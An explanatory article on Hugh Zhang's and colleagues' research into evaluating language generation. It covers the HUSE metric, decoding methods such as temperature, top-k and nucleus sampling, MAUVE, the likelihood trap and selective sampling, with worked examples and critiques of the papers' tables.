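# Hugh Zhang's early research on diversity and quality in language generation

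## Before 2019: why generated text was hard to judge

Hugh Zhang is an artificial intelligence researcher who co-wrote two papers, published in 2019 and 2021, on how to evaluate the text that language models write. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) introduced HUSE, a single score that combines human ratings with a model's own probabilities. In the 2021 paper, Zhang, Daniel Duckworth, Daphne Ippolito and Arvind Neelakantan compared ways of sampling text from a model at equal levels of diversity. Both papers distinguish quality, which is how good human raters find individual outputs, from diversity, which is how much of the range of acceptable texts a model produces. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, and the usual tests of the late 2010s made that hard to notice.

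Zhang was then a researcher in the Stanford NLP (natural language processing) Group, which studies how computers can work with human language. He also co-founded The Gradient, an AI magazine that students and researchers at the Stanford AI Lab started in 2017.

### From probabilities to text

Given some words, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for": their example model puts 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To write, a program picks one of these words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Whole words will do for the explanation.)

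The same numbers give a probability for a whole text. One multiplies them along the way:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The decoding method is the rule for picking each word. A model and its decoding method together assign a probability to every possible text, and these probabilities make up the model distribution. The standard for comparison is the reference distribution, usually the distribution of texts that people write.

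Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a tutorial from a company that hosts AI models, uses a small example. After "The", the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "nice", 0.4 to "dog" and 0.1 to "car". After "The nice", the most likely next word is "woman", at 0.4. After "The dog", it is "has", at 0.9.

Greedy search takes the most likely word at every step. For example, it can choose "The nice woman", which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and miss "The dog has", which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Keeping two is enough to find "The dog has". With a real vocabulary, beam search may still miss the most probable text because there are too many combinations to check.

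The alternative is to draw the next word at random, in proportion to its probability. "Car" then comes up one time in ten. That is harmless here, but a real model has tens of thousands of unlikely words on offer, and Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that together they turn up too often and derail the text. Researchers use three settings to hold them down:

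- Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature t below 1 shifts probability towards the likeliest words.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest words.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of likeliest words whose probabilities sum to at least p. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it.

Applied to the word after "The", the rules give these probabilities:

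| Rule | nice | dog | car | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sampling | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.99 |

Top-k and nucleus sampling keep the same candidates for this word but differ at the next. After "The dog", the model gives "has" a probability of 0.9, so nucleus sampling keeps only that word, while top-k with k = 2 also keeps the second most likely word. The argument for nucleus sampling is that a small k makes text bland when hundreds of words would fit, and a large k allows bad words when only one or two would fit.

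Entropy, in the last column, is the average negative log-probability of a distribution's own samples. Higher entropy means more varied output. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Large Language Models* introduce temperature as the way to control entropy.

### Scores that need no human rater

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, and lower is better. Researchers set aside some human writing before training, average the negative log-probability that the model gives each word of it, and exponentiate the result. The toy model's perplexity on the last two words would be about 1.67 if the human text were "The dog has" and 2.24 if it were "The nice woman". A model that always split its probability evenly among 20 words, including the correct one, would score 20.

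Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used perplexity to compare models in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, training them on 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum. Their best model had a perplexity of 36.56 on unseen stories, lower than the 54.79 of a plain language model.

BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization, count how many words and short word sequences a generated text shares with a human one. They suit tasks where the acceptable answers resemble each other. Fan and colleagues rejected them for evaluating stories, because a good story need not share anything with the one a Reddit user happened to write.

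### A copying model and a missing sentence

That left human ratings for quality and perplexity for more or less everything else. Hashimoto and colleagues gave a counterexample to each.

A model that copies sentences from its training data can score well on human ratings even though it can't produce anything new. Raters approve of its outputs because each one is a sentence a person wrote, and they can't tell from the text they see which texts the model could never write.

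Fan and colleagues had already run into something similar. One of their baselines found the training prompt most similar to the new prompt and returned about the first 150 words of a story that a person had written for that training prompt. When crowdworkers were asked to match three stories to three prompts, the best trained model did no better than this baseline. The task tests whether a story fits its prompt, which is only one part of quality. To show the advantage of a model that writes its own stories, they had to measure how relevant the second, third and later stories for the same prompt were. Relevance fell much faster for the baseline, which soon ran out of suitable stories to copy.

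Perplexity does expose a model that copies its training text, because such a model gives new human sentences little or no probability. But it is an unreliable measure of quality. If a perfect model lost the ability to produce just one sentence in the test set, its perplexity would become infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet no reader would notice the change.

Perplexity can also give a good score to a model whose output is mostly bad. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) made this point about image models in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. If a good model is mixed with noise so that 99 outputs in 100 are noise, the good model still contributes a hundredth of its probability to every real image, so the log-probability of that image drops by at most log 100, or about 4.61. That drop is small compared with the differences between competing models,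 which can run into the thousands even on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

The argument is weaker for text, where the effect on perplexity depends on length. A loss of 4.61 raises perplexity by about 2 percent over a 200-word passage. It raises perplexity by 26 percent over a 20-word sentence, which any researcher would notice. But a model that produced noise one time in ten, often enough to annoy any reader, would have a perplexity only about half a percent higher even on the 20-word sentence.

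### What papers reported in 2018

To see what researchers did about this, Hashimoto and colleagues went through the 26 papers on text generation at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the main conferences in the field.

| Evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Human evaluation only | 6 |
| Human evaluation and a diversity measure, such as perplexity or n-gram diversity | 14 |
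| No human judgments | 6 |

Fourteen papers reported both human ratings and a measure of diversity. When that measure was perplexity, the two numbers almost always described different systems. Researchers computed perplexity from the model's full probabilities, which is the distribution that plain sampling draws from, but they showed raters text generated with beam search. A reader who saw a low perplexity next to a high rating would conclude that the model was both diverse and good. The numbers supported only the claim that it was diverse with sampling and good with beam search, and nobody can use both at once. The count of fourteen does not separate perplexity from other diversity measures, so it does not establish how many of these papers made this mistake.

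This was probably partly for convenience. Perplexity is no longer a useful measure when the choice of words is restricted. With top-k sampling at k = 10, any human text that contains a word outside the ten most likely has probability zero, and one such text makes the whole score infinite. Fan and colleagues, for instance, reported perplexity for the full model, while their raters read stories sampled from the ten most likely words at a tuned temperature.

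The same network can produce very different text depending on how words are chosen from its predictions. Holtzman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, then computed the model's perplexity on its own output. Human continuations scored 12.38, and generated text should score close to that, since text can be too predictable as well as too surprising. Plain sampling scored 22.73 and beam search 1.48. Given a prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, and plain sampling produced a muddled passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros". With a beam of 64 or more partial texts, beam search returned nothing, because stopping immediately was the most probable continuation it found.

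These results also qualify the HUSE paper's complaint. The paper treats beam search as the high-quality setting, which is fair for translation or headlines, where the input leaves little room for variation. On long open-ended text, beam search often fails on quality as well as diversity.

N-gram diversity, another measure in use at the time, also has a fault. An n-gram is a run of n words. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) tried to stop chatbots from giving stock replies. Their baseline, trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles, ranked "I don't know" as the top answer to "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?" Sensible candidates such as "My name is Robert" ranked well below it. To measure progress, they divided the number of different words in all the replies by the total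 number of words, and called this score distinct-1. Distinct-2 does the same with pairs of words. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" to everything scores close to zero.

But Hashimoto and colleagues objected that the count runs across all the questions together. A chatbot with a different canned answer for each of a thousand questions would have high distinct-1 and distinct-2 scores, even though it would always give the same reply to the same question. The scores cannot distinguish this chatbot from one that has many good replies to each question, which is the ability that matters for dialogue or stories.

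Even with a sound diversity measure, quality and diversity would have been on separate scales, so nobody could have worked out whether a gain in quality ratings was worth the loss of variety.

### Zhang on the GPT-2 samples

Another common, cruder evaluation method was to print a few good examples. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, did this with stories including the one about unicorns. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that staff had hand-picked the samples, which were generated with top-k sampling, and believed them "not too unrepresentative". OpenAI also reported that getting a good sample took a few tries, and that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus.

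OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse, and Zhang argued for its release in an essay that same month for The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He wrote that OpenAI had chosen both the prompt and the best of several runs. The prompt, about unicorns that speak English, was already absurd, so an absurd continuation could seem fitting. He still found contradictions in the story. The unicorns are named for their "distinctive horn" but have four horns a sentence later, and the prompt presents the discovery as news, but in the continuation it explains a mystery almost two centuries old. He compared this with programs that use fixed rules to produce grammatical but meaningless essays and mathematics papers, and wrote that generating valid sentences is easy but generating coherence is hard.

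He had also looked at unselected output, but Alec Radford, one of the researchers behind GPT-2, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. The raw samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories" than the essay had first said, and he corrected the text. In the revised version, Zhang still reports similar lapses of coherence in the raw output, but rates GPT-2 above any other generative language model he had seen.

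The correction makes the charge that OpenAI's selection had flattered the model much weaker. But a handful of printed examples, selected or not, still cannot show what a model never writes. Finding that out requires a large number of samples or the model's probabilities. In May 2019 OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each model size, both with and without top-k sampling, along with some of the human web text from GPT-2's training data.

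## 2019: HUSE, one score from human ratings and model probabilities

Hashimoto and colleagues presented HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) in June 2019 at the North American conference of the ACL. It uses a model's probabilities to detect text the model never generates and human ratings to detect text it generates badly. The score normally lies between 0 and 1.

### A guessing game

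Suppose a coin toss decides whether a text comes from the reference distribution or from the model, and a player has to guess which. The player knows the context x, such as a news story, and the text y, such as a headline for it. Random guessing is wrong half the time. The best possible player, or optimal discriminator, knows both distributions exactly. Hashimoto and colleagues define their ideal score as twice this player's error rate:

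L* = 2 × min P(f(x, y) ≠ z)

Here z is the true source, f is a rule for guessing it, and the minimum is over all possible rules. If the model and the reference have no texts in common, the best rule is always right and L* is 0. If the two distributions are identical, no rule can beat chance and L* is 1.

The best rule follows from Bayes' rule. Because the coin is fair, the probability that a text came from the reference is

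P(reference | x, y) = p_ref(y | x) / (p_ref(y | x) + p_model(y | x))

This is above one half exactly when p_ref is larger than p_model, so the best player picks whichever source gives the text the higher probability. Grammar, topic and wording can help someone estimate the two probabilities, but once both are known, no other feature of the text can improve the guess.

The same rule makes L* easy to calculate. The best player is wrong when a text came from the source that was less likely to produce it. For any one text, that happens with probability ½ × min(p_ref, p_model). Adding this up over all texts and doubling it gives the overlap of the two distributions:

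L* = Σ min(p_ref, p_model) = 1 − ½ Σ |p_ref − p_model|

The term after the minus sign is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A footnote in the paper's main text leaves out the ½, but the proof in the appendix includes it. Without the ½, two distributions with no overlap would have an L* of −1.

Take a context with four acceptable sentences, each of which people write a quarter of the time, and two imperfect models:

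| Text | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **L\*** | | **0.28** | **0.80** |

Model A nearly always writes the same sentence. Its overlap with the reference is 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.28, although a rater would find nothing wrong with any of its outputs. Model B covers everything people write, but one output in five is gibberish, so its overlap is 4 × 0.20 = 0.80.

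L* ranks Model B far above Model A, while most raters would rank Model A higher. Which ranking is right depends on the task. Model A is better for someone who needs one good headline, and Hashimoto and colleagues accept that some tasks require only quality. They designed the score for tasks like dialogue and storytelling, where they want a model to be able to produce every good answer.

### Replacing the unknown probability

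Researchers can calculate p_model, but nobody knows how likely people are to write a particular headline. One alternative is to train a classifier to distinguish human text from model text directly. Hashimoto and colleagues thought this might be almost as hard as generating good text, and existing learned metrics, such as ADEM, a chatbot metric trained to predict human ratings, did not generalize well. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) contrasts ADEM with HUSE, which combines actual human ratings with the model's probabilities.

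To estimate p_ref, Hashimoto and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, how typical each text was. The six options ran from "very typical" to "invalid", which meant ungrammatical or factually wrong. The average of 20 answers is the text's human judgment score (HJ). In a test on Reddit comments, the correlation between HJ and the logarithm of a sentence's frequency was 0.92.

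The ratings do not need to be probabilities, because any rescaling that keeps the same information gives the same L*. If the ratings lose I bits of information about the best player's guess, the paper's bound puts the score at most 2(1 − 2⁻ᴵ) above L*. A loss of 0.1 bits would allow an error of up to 0.13. The paper includes no estimate of I for its own tasks, so the main evidence for the ratings is the Reddit correlation.

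That evidence is weaker than 0.92 makes it look. Frequency is informative only for sentences that recur, and the researchers chose Reddit partly because its sentences are short enough to recur. Most headlines and story endings appear once at most, so nobody can check their ratings against frequency. Typicality is also a peculiar kind of quality, because a rater who follows the instructions should mark a brilliant but unexpected headline as rare.

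The full procedure is:

1. Take 100 contexts, with one human text and one model text for each.
2. Collect 20 typicality ratings for each of the 200 texts and average them.
3. Calculate the log-probability that the model gives each text, and divide it by the text's length.
4. Treat each text as a point with these two coordinates, rescaled to have equal variance.
5. Guess the source of each text from its 16 nearest neighbors among the other points.
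6. Double the share of wrong guesses. This is HUSE.

The proof doesn't require dividing by length. Hashimoto and colleagues did it because it gave lower scores, which is a legitimate reason. A classifier with incomplete information can't do better than the best possible classifier, so apart from sampling error, any choice of features gives a score at or above L*, and a lower score is closer to L*.

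Repeating the procedure with the ratings alone gives the quality part, HUSE-Q. If adding the model's probabilities then makes the guesses more accurate, the paper attributes the improvement to missing diversity:

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

With ideal classifiers, Model A has a HUSE-Q of 1, because its sentences are all as typical as the human ones, and a HUSE-D of 0.28. For Model B, the classifier can detect the gibberish from the ratings alone, and the probabilities don't improve its accuracy. Model B has a HUSE-Q of 0.80 and a HUSE-D of 1, so it falls short only in quality.

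### Results on four tasks

Hashimoto and colleagues tested four kinds of single-sentence writing: headlines for news stories, last sentences for short stories, replies to Reddit comments, and news sentences with no prompt (language modeling). They compared plain sampling (temperature 1.0) with sampling at lower temperatures. For stories, they also tested a retrieval system that returned the best match from the training data. They left out beam search because they expected its lack of diversity to put HUSE near zero.

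Each evaluation needed 4,000 ratings. At the paper's rate of one dollar for 25 ratings, that comes to $160 in pay, before any fees.

| Task | Method | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Summarization | Temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Story generation | Temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story generation | Retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
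| Dialogue | Temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dialogue | Temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Language modeling | Temperature 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 cuts HUSE by half, from 0.53 to 0.26, because the model stops producing much of what people write. Judged by ratings alone, the same change looks like a huge improvement, with the headlines going from fairly easy to tell apart from human ones (0.58) to nearly indistinguishable (0.92).

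One story in the summarization test was about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, firing their president and general manager. The model's headline and the human one, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", both had an average rating of 4.3, so only the model's probabilities distinguished them. The model gave the human headline an extremely low probability, since "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two jobs.

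The drop in HUSE for dialogue, from 0.56 to 0.49, could easily be chance. With 200 guesses per score, the sampling error on HUSE is about 0.06, by a rough calculation that treats the guesses as independent. The drop for headlines is more than three times its standard error, so only the headline task supports the claim that low temperature makes the overall score worse. The safer conclusion is that in both tasks a large gain in ratings brought no gain in HUSE.

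The last row contains an error. It lists a HUSE-D of 1.02 for language modeling, but the formula gives 0.98. The caption says HUSE-D can exceed 1 when HUSE-Q is larger than HUSE, but under the formula HUSE-D would then be below 1. Perhaps the table swaps HUSE and HUSE-Q, or someone reversed a sign. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

A more serious problem with HUSE-D is that it can never be lower than 1 − HUSE-Q, because HUSE cannot be negative. The retrieval system has only one answer for each story, the least diversity possible, but its HUSE-D is 0.53, the minimum for a system with a HUSE-Q of 0.47. Similarly, the HUSE-D of 0.91 for stories at temperature 1.0 is weak evidence of diversity, because the minimum there was 0.85. HUSE-D values are therefore only meaningfully comparable between systems of similar quality.

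Plain sampling also scored well on diversity in the other three tasks, where the minimum was much lower. Hashimoto and colleagues concluded that human ratings are enough for systems that use plain sampling. By the same evidence, ratings are misleading for systems that use low temperatures, which people choose when they want better-looking text.

### What a high score leaves open

A low HUSE score is strong evidence against a model, because a simple classifier has distinguished the model's texts from human ones. A high score does not prove that the model is good, because the ratings may be too noisy to reveal its faults. For example, if raters miss a false claim, their ratings will not lower the model's score for making it.

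Hashimoto and colleagues judged that up to 20 percent of the ratings in these experiments were of low quality, although the errors seemed unrelated to which sentence was being rated. When they recalculated HUSE with fewer raters, ten were enough for the stories, which were easy to tell apart. Accurate scores for summarization needed more than 20, which is more than they used, so their summarization scores are probably somewhat too high.

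All of this evidence is about single sentences, so the 0.86 for language modeling doesn't measure whether the model could write a coherent article, in which the sentences must be consistent with each other.

### HUSE in the nucleus sampling paper

Holtzman and colleagues soon applied HUSE to longer text, continuations of up to 200 tokens by GPT-2 Large. At first, top-k and nucleus sampling scored close to zero, even though people preferred their output. Most long human texts contain at least one word that these methods exclude, so the methods assign those texts a probability of zero, which lets the classifier recognize them as human. The low scores are correct in terms of the guessing game, because the truncated model cannot write those texts. But they are useless for comparing truncated methods, which would all score about the same.

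To solve this, they mixed the truncated distribution with the model's original one, giving the original a weight of 0.1, and generated the texts for HUSE from the mixture. They collected 20 ratings for each of 200 texts per method and used 13 neighbors instead of 16.

| Method | HUSE |
|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Plain sampling | 0.67 |
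| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 0.08 |

Holtzman and colleagues concluded that nucleus sampling was the best method overall. HUSE alone does not establish this, because its lead over top-k with k = 640 is 0.03 and the sampling error on each score is about 0.05, assuming they used as many human texts as generated ones. The mixing also means the scores are for slightly different methods from the ones people use. If the mixing happened at every token, nucleus sampling would pick a normally excluded token up to 0.5 percent of the time, or about once in a 200-token passage.

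A temperature of 0.9 did better than plain sampling here, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues had found that lowering the temperature could not easily raise HUSE. Text length plausibly explains the difference. A badly chosen word in a long passage can spoil everything after it, so avoiding unlikely words helps more there than in a single sentence.

### MAUVE, a version without raters

In *MAUVE* (2021), Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues wrote that HUSE requires expensive human ratings and that it is unclear how to use it with decoding methods that give some texts a probability of zero. They described their own measure as a complement to HUSE rather than a replacement.

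MAUVE needs only samples, typically thousands of human texts and thousands from the model. A language model such as GPT-2 Large turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. An algorithm sorts all the embeddings into clusters, 500 by default, and counts the human and model texts in each. The counts form two histograms, which replace the unmanageable distributions over texts. MAUVE then measures how far each histogram is from a blend of the two, which keeps the result finite even if some clusters contain only human texts. The human histogram is far from the blend when the model fails to write things that people write, and the model histogram is far from the blend when the model writes things that people don't. Varying the blend from mostly human to mostly model traces a curve, and the area under the curve is the score. The maximum score is 1, for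 identical distributions.

On GPT-2's continuations of web text, greedy search had a MAUVE score of 0.02, plain sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94. Across eight combinations of model size and decoding method, MAUVE's ranking correlated at 0.95 with people's judgments of which text was more human-like. But those people were comparing individual continuations, so the result mostly validates MAUVE as a measure of quality. The better evidence on diversity is MAUVE's correlation with the accuracy of trained classifiers, which can in principle learn what a model leaves out. That correlation was 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories.

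Later work has clarified what MAUVE depends on. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a longer follow-up, the measure did poorly when it used counts of word sequences instead of good embeddings. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) attributes most of MAUVE's success to the clusters, which respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface change. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found that the score still changed with the number of samples at 5,000 texts, and that MAUVE did not detect the damage when they replaced random tokens at the start of a text. Pillutla and colleagues had found that the number of clusters hardly affects how MAUVE ranks models. These findings are compatible, but they mean that scores from papers with different settings are not comparable.

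### Which models still reveal their probabilities

HUSE requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its own text and to the human text. In 2026 the main commercial models mostly do not provide these. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if reasoning is switched off. They cannot switch it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

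The log-probabilities that developers can get may not be enough to compute HUSE. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off received log-probabilities for the tokens the model had produced, sometimes with a few alternatives. HUSE also needs log-probabilities for a headline that a person wrote, and these requests do not return scores for text the developer supplies.

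Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty in the response. On Google's forum, a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why the feature had stopped working after Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply was that the change was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

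Researchers can still calculate HUSE for models with downloadable weights, since they can run any text through the model themselves. Models that reason before answering are harder to evaluate, even with the weights. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so the answer's probability is a sum over all of them, which nobody can compute exactly. Researchers could estimate the sum by sampling many chains, but an unusual human sentence might have a probability close to zero under almost every sampled chain.

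## 2020 to 2021: comparing decoding methods at equal diversity

A model gets a perfect HUSE score by matching the reference distribution exactly, so it has to reproduce any human mistakes in the reference texts at the same rate. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) objected in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that a perfect model would not copy human errors. They wanted a measure that could also identify text that is better than human writing.

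Hashimoto and colleagues had anticipated part of this. A footnote in the HUSE paper allows the reference distribution to come from experts instead of ordinary human writing. That would remove ordinary mistakes from the reference, but a model that wrote better than the experts would still lose points for differing from them.

The 2020 preprint sets a different goal:

G(p) = Q(p) + λH(p)

Here p is the model distribution, Q is the average human rating of texts drawn from it, and H is its entropy. The weight λ reflects how much variety matters for the task, so it is close to zero for translation and large for a chatbot.

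The formula has no reference distribution, so a model can score better than people do. But entropy counts any variety, including noise. In the earlier four-sentence HUSE example, the human reference has an entropy of 2 bits. Model B, which writes gibberish one time in five, has 2.32 bits, so only the ratings lower its score.

Nobody knows the right λ for a task, so Zhang and colleagues compared decoding methods at equal entropy. The λH terms are then equal, and the method with the better ratings has the higher G whatever λ is.

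### The experiment

They used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The model continued 48 prompts, each the first 20 words of a news article, and each continuation was 30 tokens long. They ran temperature, top-k (k from 1 to 1,000) and nucleus sampling (p from 0.1 to 0.9) at five settings each. They also tested selective sampling, a new method of their own, for a total of 20 configurations. They generated ten continuations per prompt with each configuration, or 9,600 texts in all.

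Crowdworkers first had to pass a test, because early trials had attracted people who gave every text the same label. In each task, they labeled five continuations of one prompt on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". They often disagreed about labels but agreed more about which of two texts was better, so Zhang and colleagues compared the labels in pairs. The text with the higher label got +1 and the other got −1, and ties got 0. A configuration's score is its average over all its pairs.

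The paper reports over 38,000 paired ratings, but this is less evidence than it sounds, because they come from only 9,650 labels, about one per continuation. Each of the 1,930 tasks had five labels, which form ten pairs. The analysis counts each pair in both directions, which gives 38,600 paired ratings.

Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa of 0.196 for five raters per task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues argued that text quality has no universally accepted standard and that their averages were repeatable. Before the main study, they had sent the same 150 tasks to one group of raters at midnight and another at noon. Both groups preferred nucleus sampling on average and strongly disliked plain sampling. This is good evidence for the broad ranking, but it does not check the comparison at equal entropy because it pools all the settings of each method.

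In the main study, plain sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings. The paper's explanation is that training penalizes a model for giving human text a low probability, but does much less to stop it from giving some probability to bad text. Stricter settings raised the ratings and lowered the entropy. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling were about equally good over a wide range of entropy. They differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling beat top-k and top-k beat temperature.

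This makes it risky to compare methods at one setting each. If a researcher tests top-k with k = 10 against nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, top-k may well get better ratings just because its text is less varied. A different k could reverse the result. In the nucleus sampling paper's HUSE results, changing k affected the score far more than switching from the better top-k setting to nucleus sampling.

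### The likelihood trap

All three methods shift a model's output towards text it assigns high probability. To find out how far that helps, Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 100 continuations with a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern the researchers named the likelihood trap.

For a 30-token text, and assuming natural logarithms, −58.09 means that the model gave each token a probability of about 14 percent on average (the geometric mean). The paper prints examples from both sides of the turning point. These are continuations of a sentence about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team:

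| Continuation | Log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, beginning "mental Tough O'Rourke Tough apology" | −177 | 0.3% |
| A sensible sentence about the team's players | −74 | 8% |
| A few new words, then the prompt again | −14 | 63% |

Once a model starts copying its prompt, each next word is easy to predict, which is why the repetitive text is so probable.

The exact turning point is unreliable because the curve has only 20 points, each an average over five texts, which is too little data to justify two decimal places. The general pattern has more support, since translation researchers already knew that a wider beam search, which finds more probable translations, could lower BLEU scores. The preprint added measurements of ratings across the whole range of probabilities. It leaves the cause open, though it cites translation research that attributed the problem to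 bad training examples and avoided it with a small, carefully checked dataset.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an explanation from information theory. A text's information content is its negative log-probability, and a model's entropy is the average information content of its samples. They argue that people expect text to carry about this average amount, and find it dull if it carries much less and hard to follow if it carries much more. They compare this with flipping a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, where the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads but nobody would expect to see it.

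They tested the idea on stories and news summaries. For each input, they took the human text and the three best-rated texts, and counted how many had information content within one standard deviation of the model's entropy. This share was significantly higher than for plain samples from the same model. Texts inside this range also got better ratings on average than texts outside it.

However, fewer than 5 percent of the texts were on the improbable side of the range, so the test mostly covers text that is too probable. Having the right amount of information is also not enough to make a text good. By definition, the information in plain samples averages out to the expected amount, but Zhang and colleagues' raters liked them least.

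The likelihood trap also depends on the task. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, found that more probable text was generally better in translation and summarization, but worse in story generation. Greedy search with a medium-sized GPT-2 got stuck in repetition in 98 percent of stories, compared with under 6 percent for nucleus sampling. In every other task they tested, fewer than 1 percent of outputs got stuck this way. They could not search for the most probable texts, which earlier work on translation had found were often empty.

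Their results only partly support the trade-off in Zhang and colleagues' title. More diversity meant lower quality in summarization and translation, but in stories the two rose together. Length is a plausible reason, since greedy search produced stories averaging about 920 tokens, which leaves far more room for repetitive loops than 30 tokens do.

### Selective sampling

If text improves with probability up to a point, a decoding method could favor probable texts directly and discard those beyond that point. Ordinary temperature favors probable texts only indirectly, because it adjusts the probabilities for one token at a time without accounting for what can follow. Global temperature raises the probability of each complete text to the power 1/τ, then rescales once over all texts. Zhang and colleagues proved that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the resulting distribution has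 the highest average log-probability under the model. Global temperature would therefore be the ideal method if log-probability were the same as quality.

The preprint shows the difference with a model that writes two tokens. The first is A or B, with equal probability. A usually leads to one particular ending, while B has two equally likely endings. At temperature 0.5, the two methods give:

| Text | Model | Ordinary temperature | Global temperature |
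|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A, second ending | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| B, first ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| B, second ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| **Total for A** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.58** |

Global temperature gives A a probability of (0.1² + 0.4²) / (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.5763, because A leads to the most probable complete text. Ordinary temperature leaves A at 0.5 at every setting, because A and B are equally likely at the step where one of them is sampled.

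The obstacle is the rescaling, which requires a sum over every possible text. With 10,000 possible tokens at each of 30 steps, there would already be 10¹²⁰ texts. Selective sampling avoids the sum with rejection sampling:

1. Generate a complete text by plain sampling.
2. Discard it if its log-probability is above a cutoff, which Zhang and colleagues set at the turning point of −58.09.
3. Otherwise, keep it with probability (P / P_cut)^(1/τ − 1), where P is the text's probability and P_cut is the probability at the cutoff.

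The method generates a text with probability P and keeps it with probability proportional to P^(1/τ − 1), so the probability of each text in the final sample is proportional to P^(1/τ), as intended. The cutoff also makes the method practical. At a global temperature of 0.5, the method always keeps a text at the cutoff, but without the cutoff it would keep that text about once in 10²⁵ tries. Even with the cutoff, the method is wasteful. It would keep the sensible Falcons continuation, which has a log probability of −74, about once in eight million tries.

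Selective sampling did consistently worse than all the other methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons.

First, two texts can have the same overall probability for different reasons. One may use moderately likely words throughout, while the other has mostly predictable words and a few absurd ones. Token-by-token methods avoid the absurd words, but selective sampling chooses among plain samples by their total probability alone. To test this explanation, the researchers paired texts from three common decoding settings with plain samples of equal log-probability. Raters clearly preferred the temperature 0.7 texts to the plain samples, but the results for the other two settings were less clear, so the explanation has only partial support.

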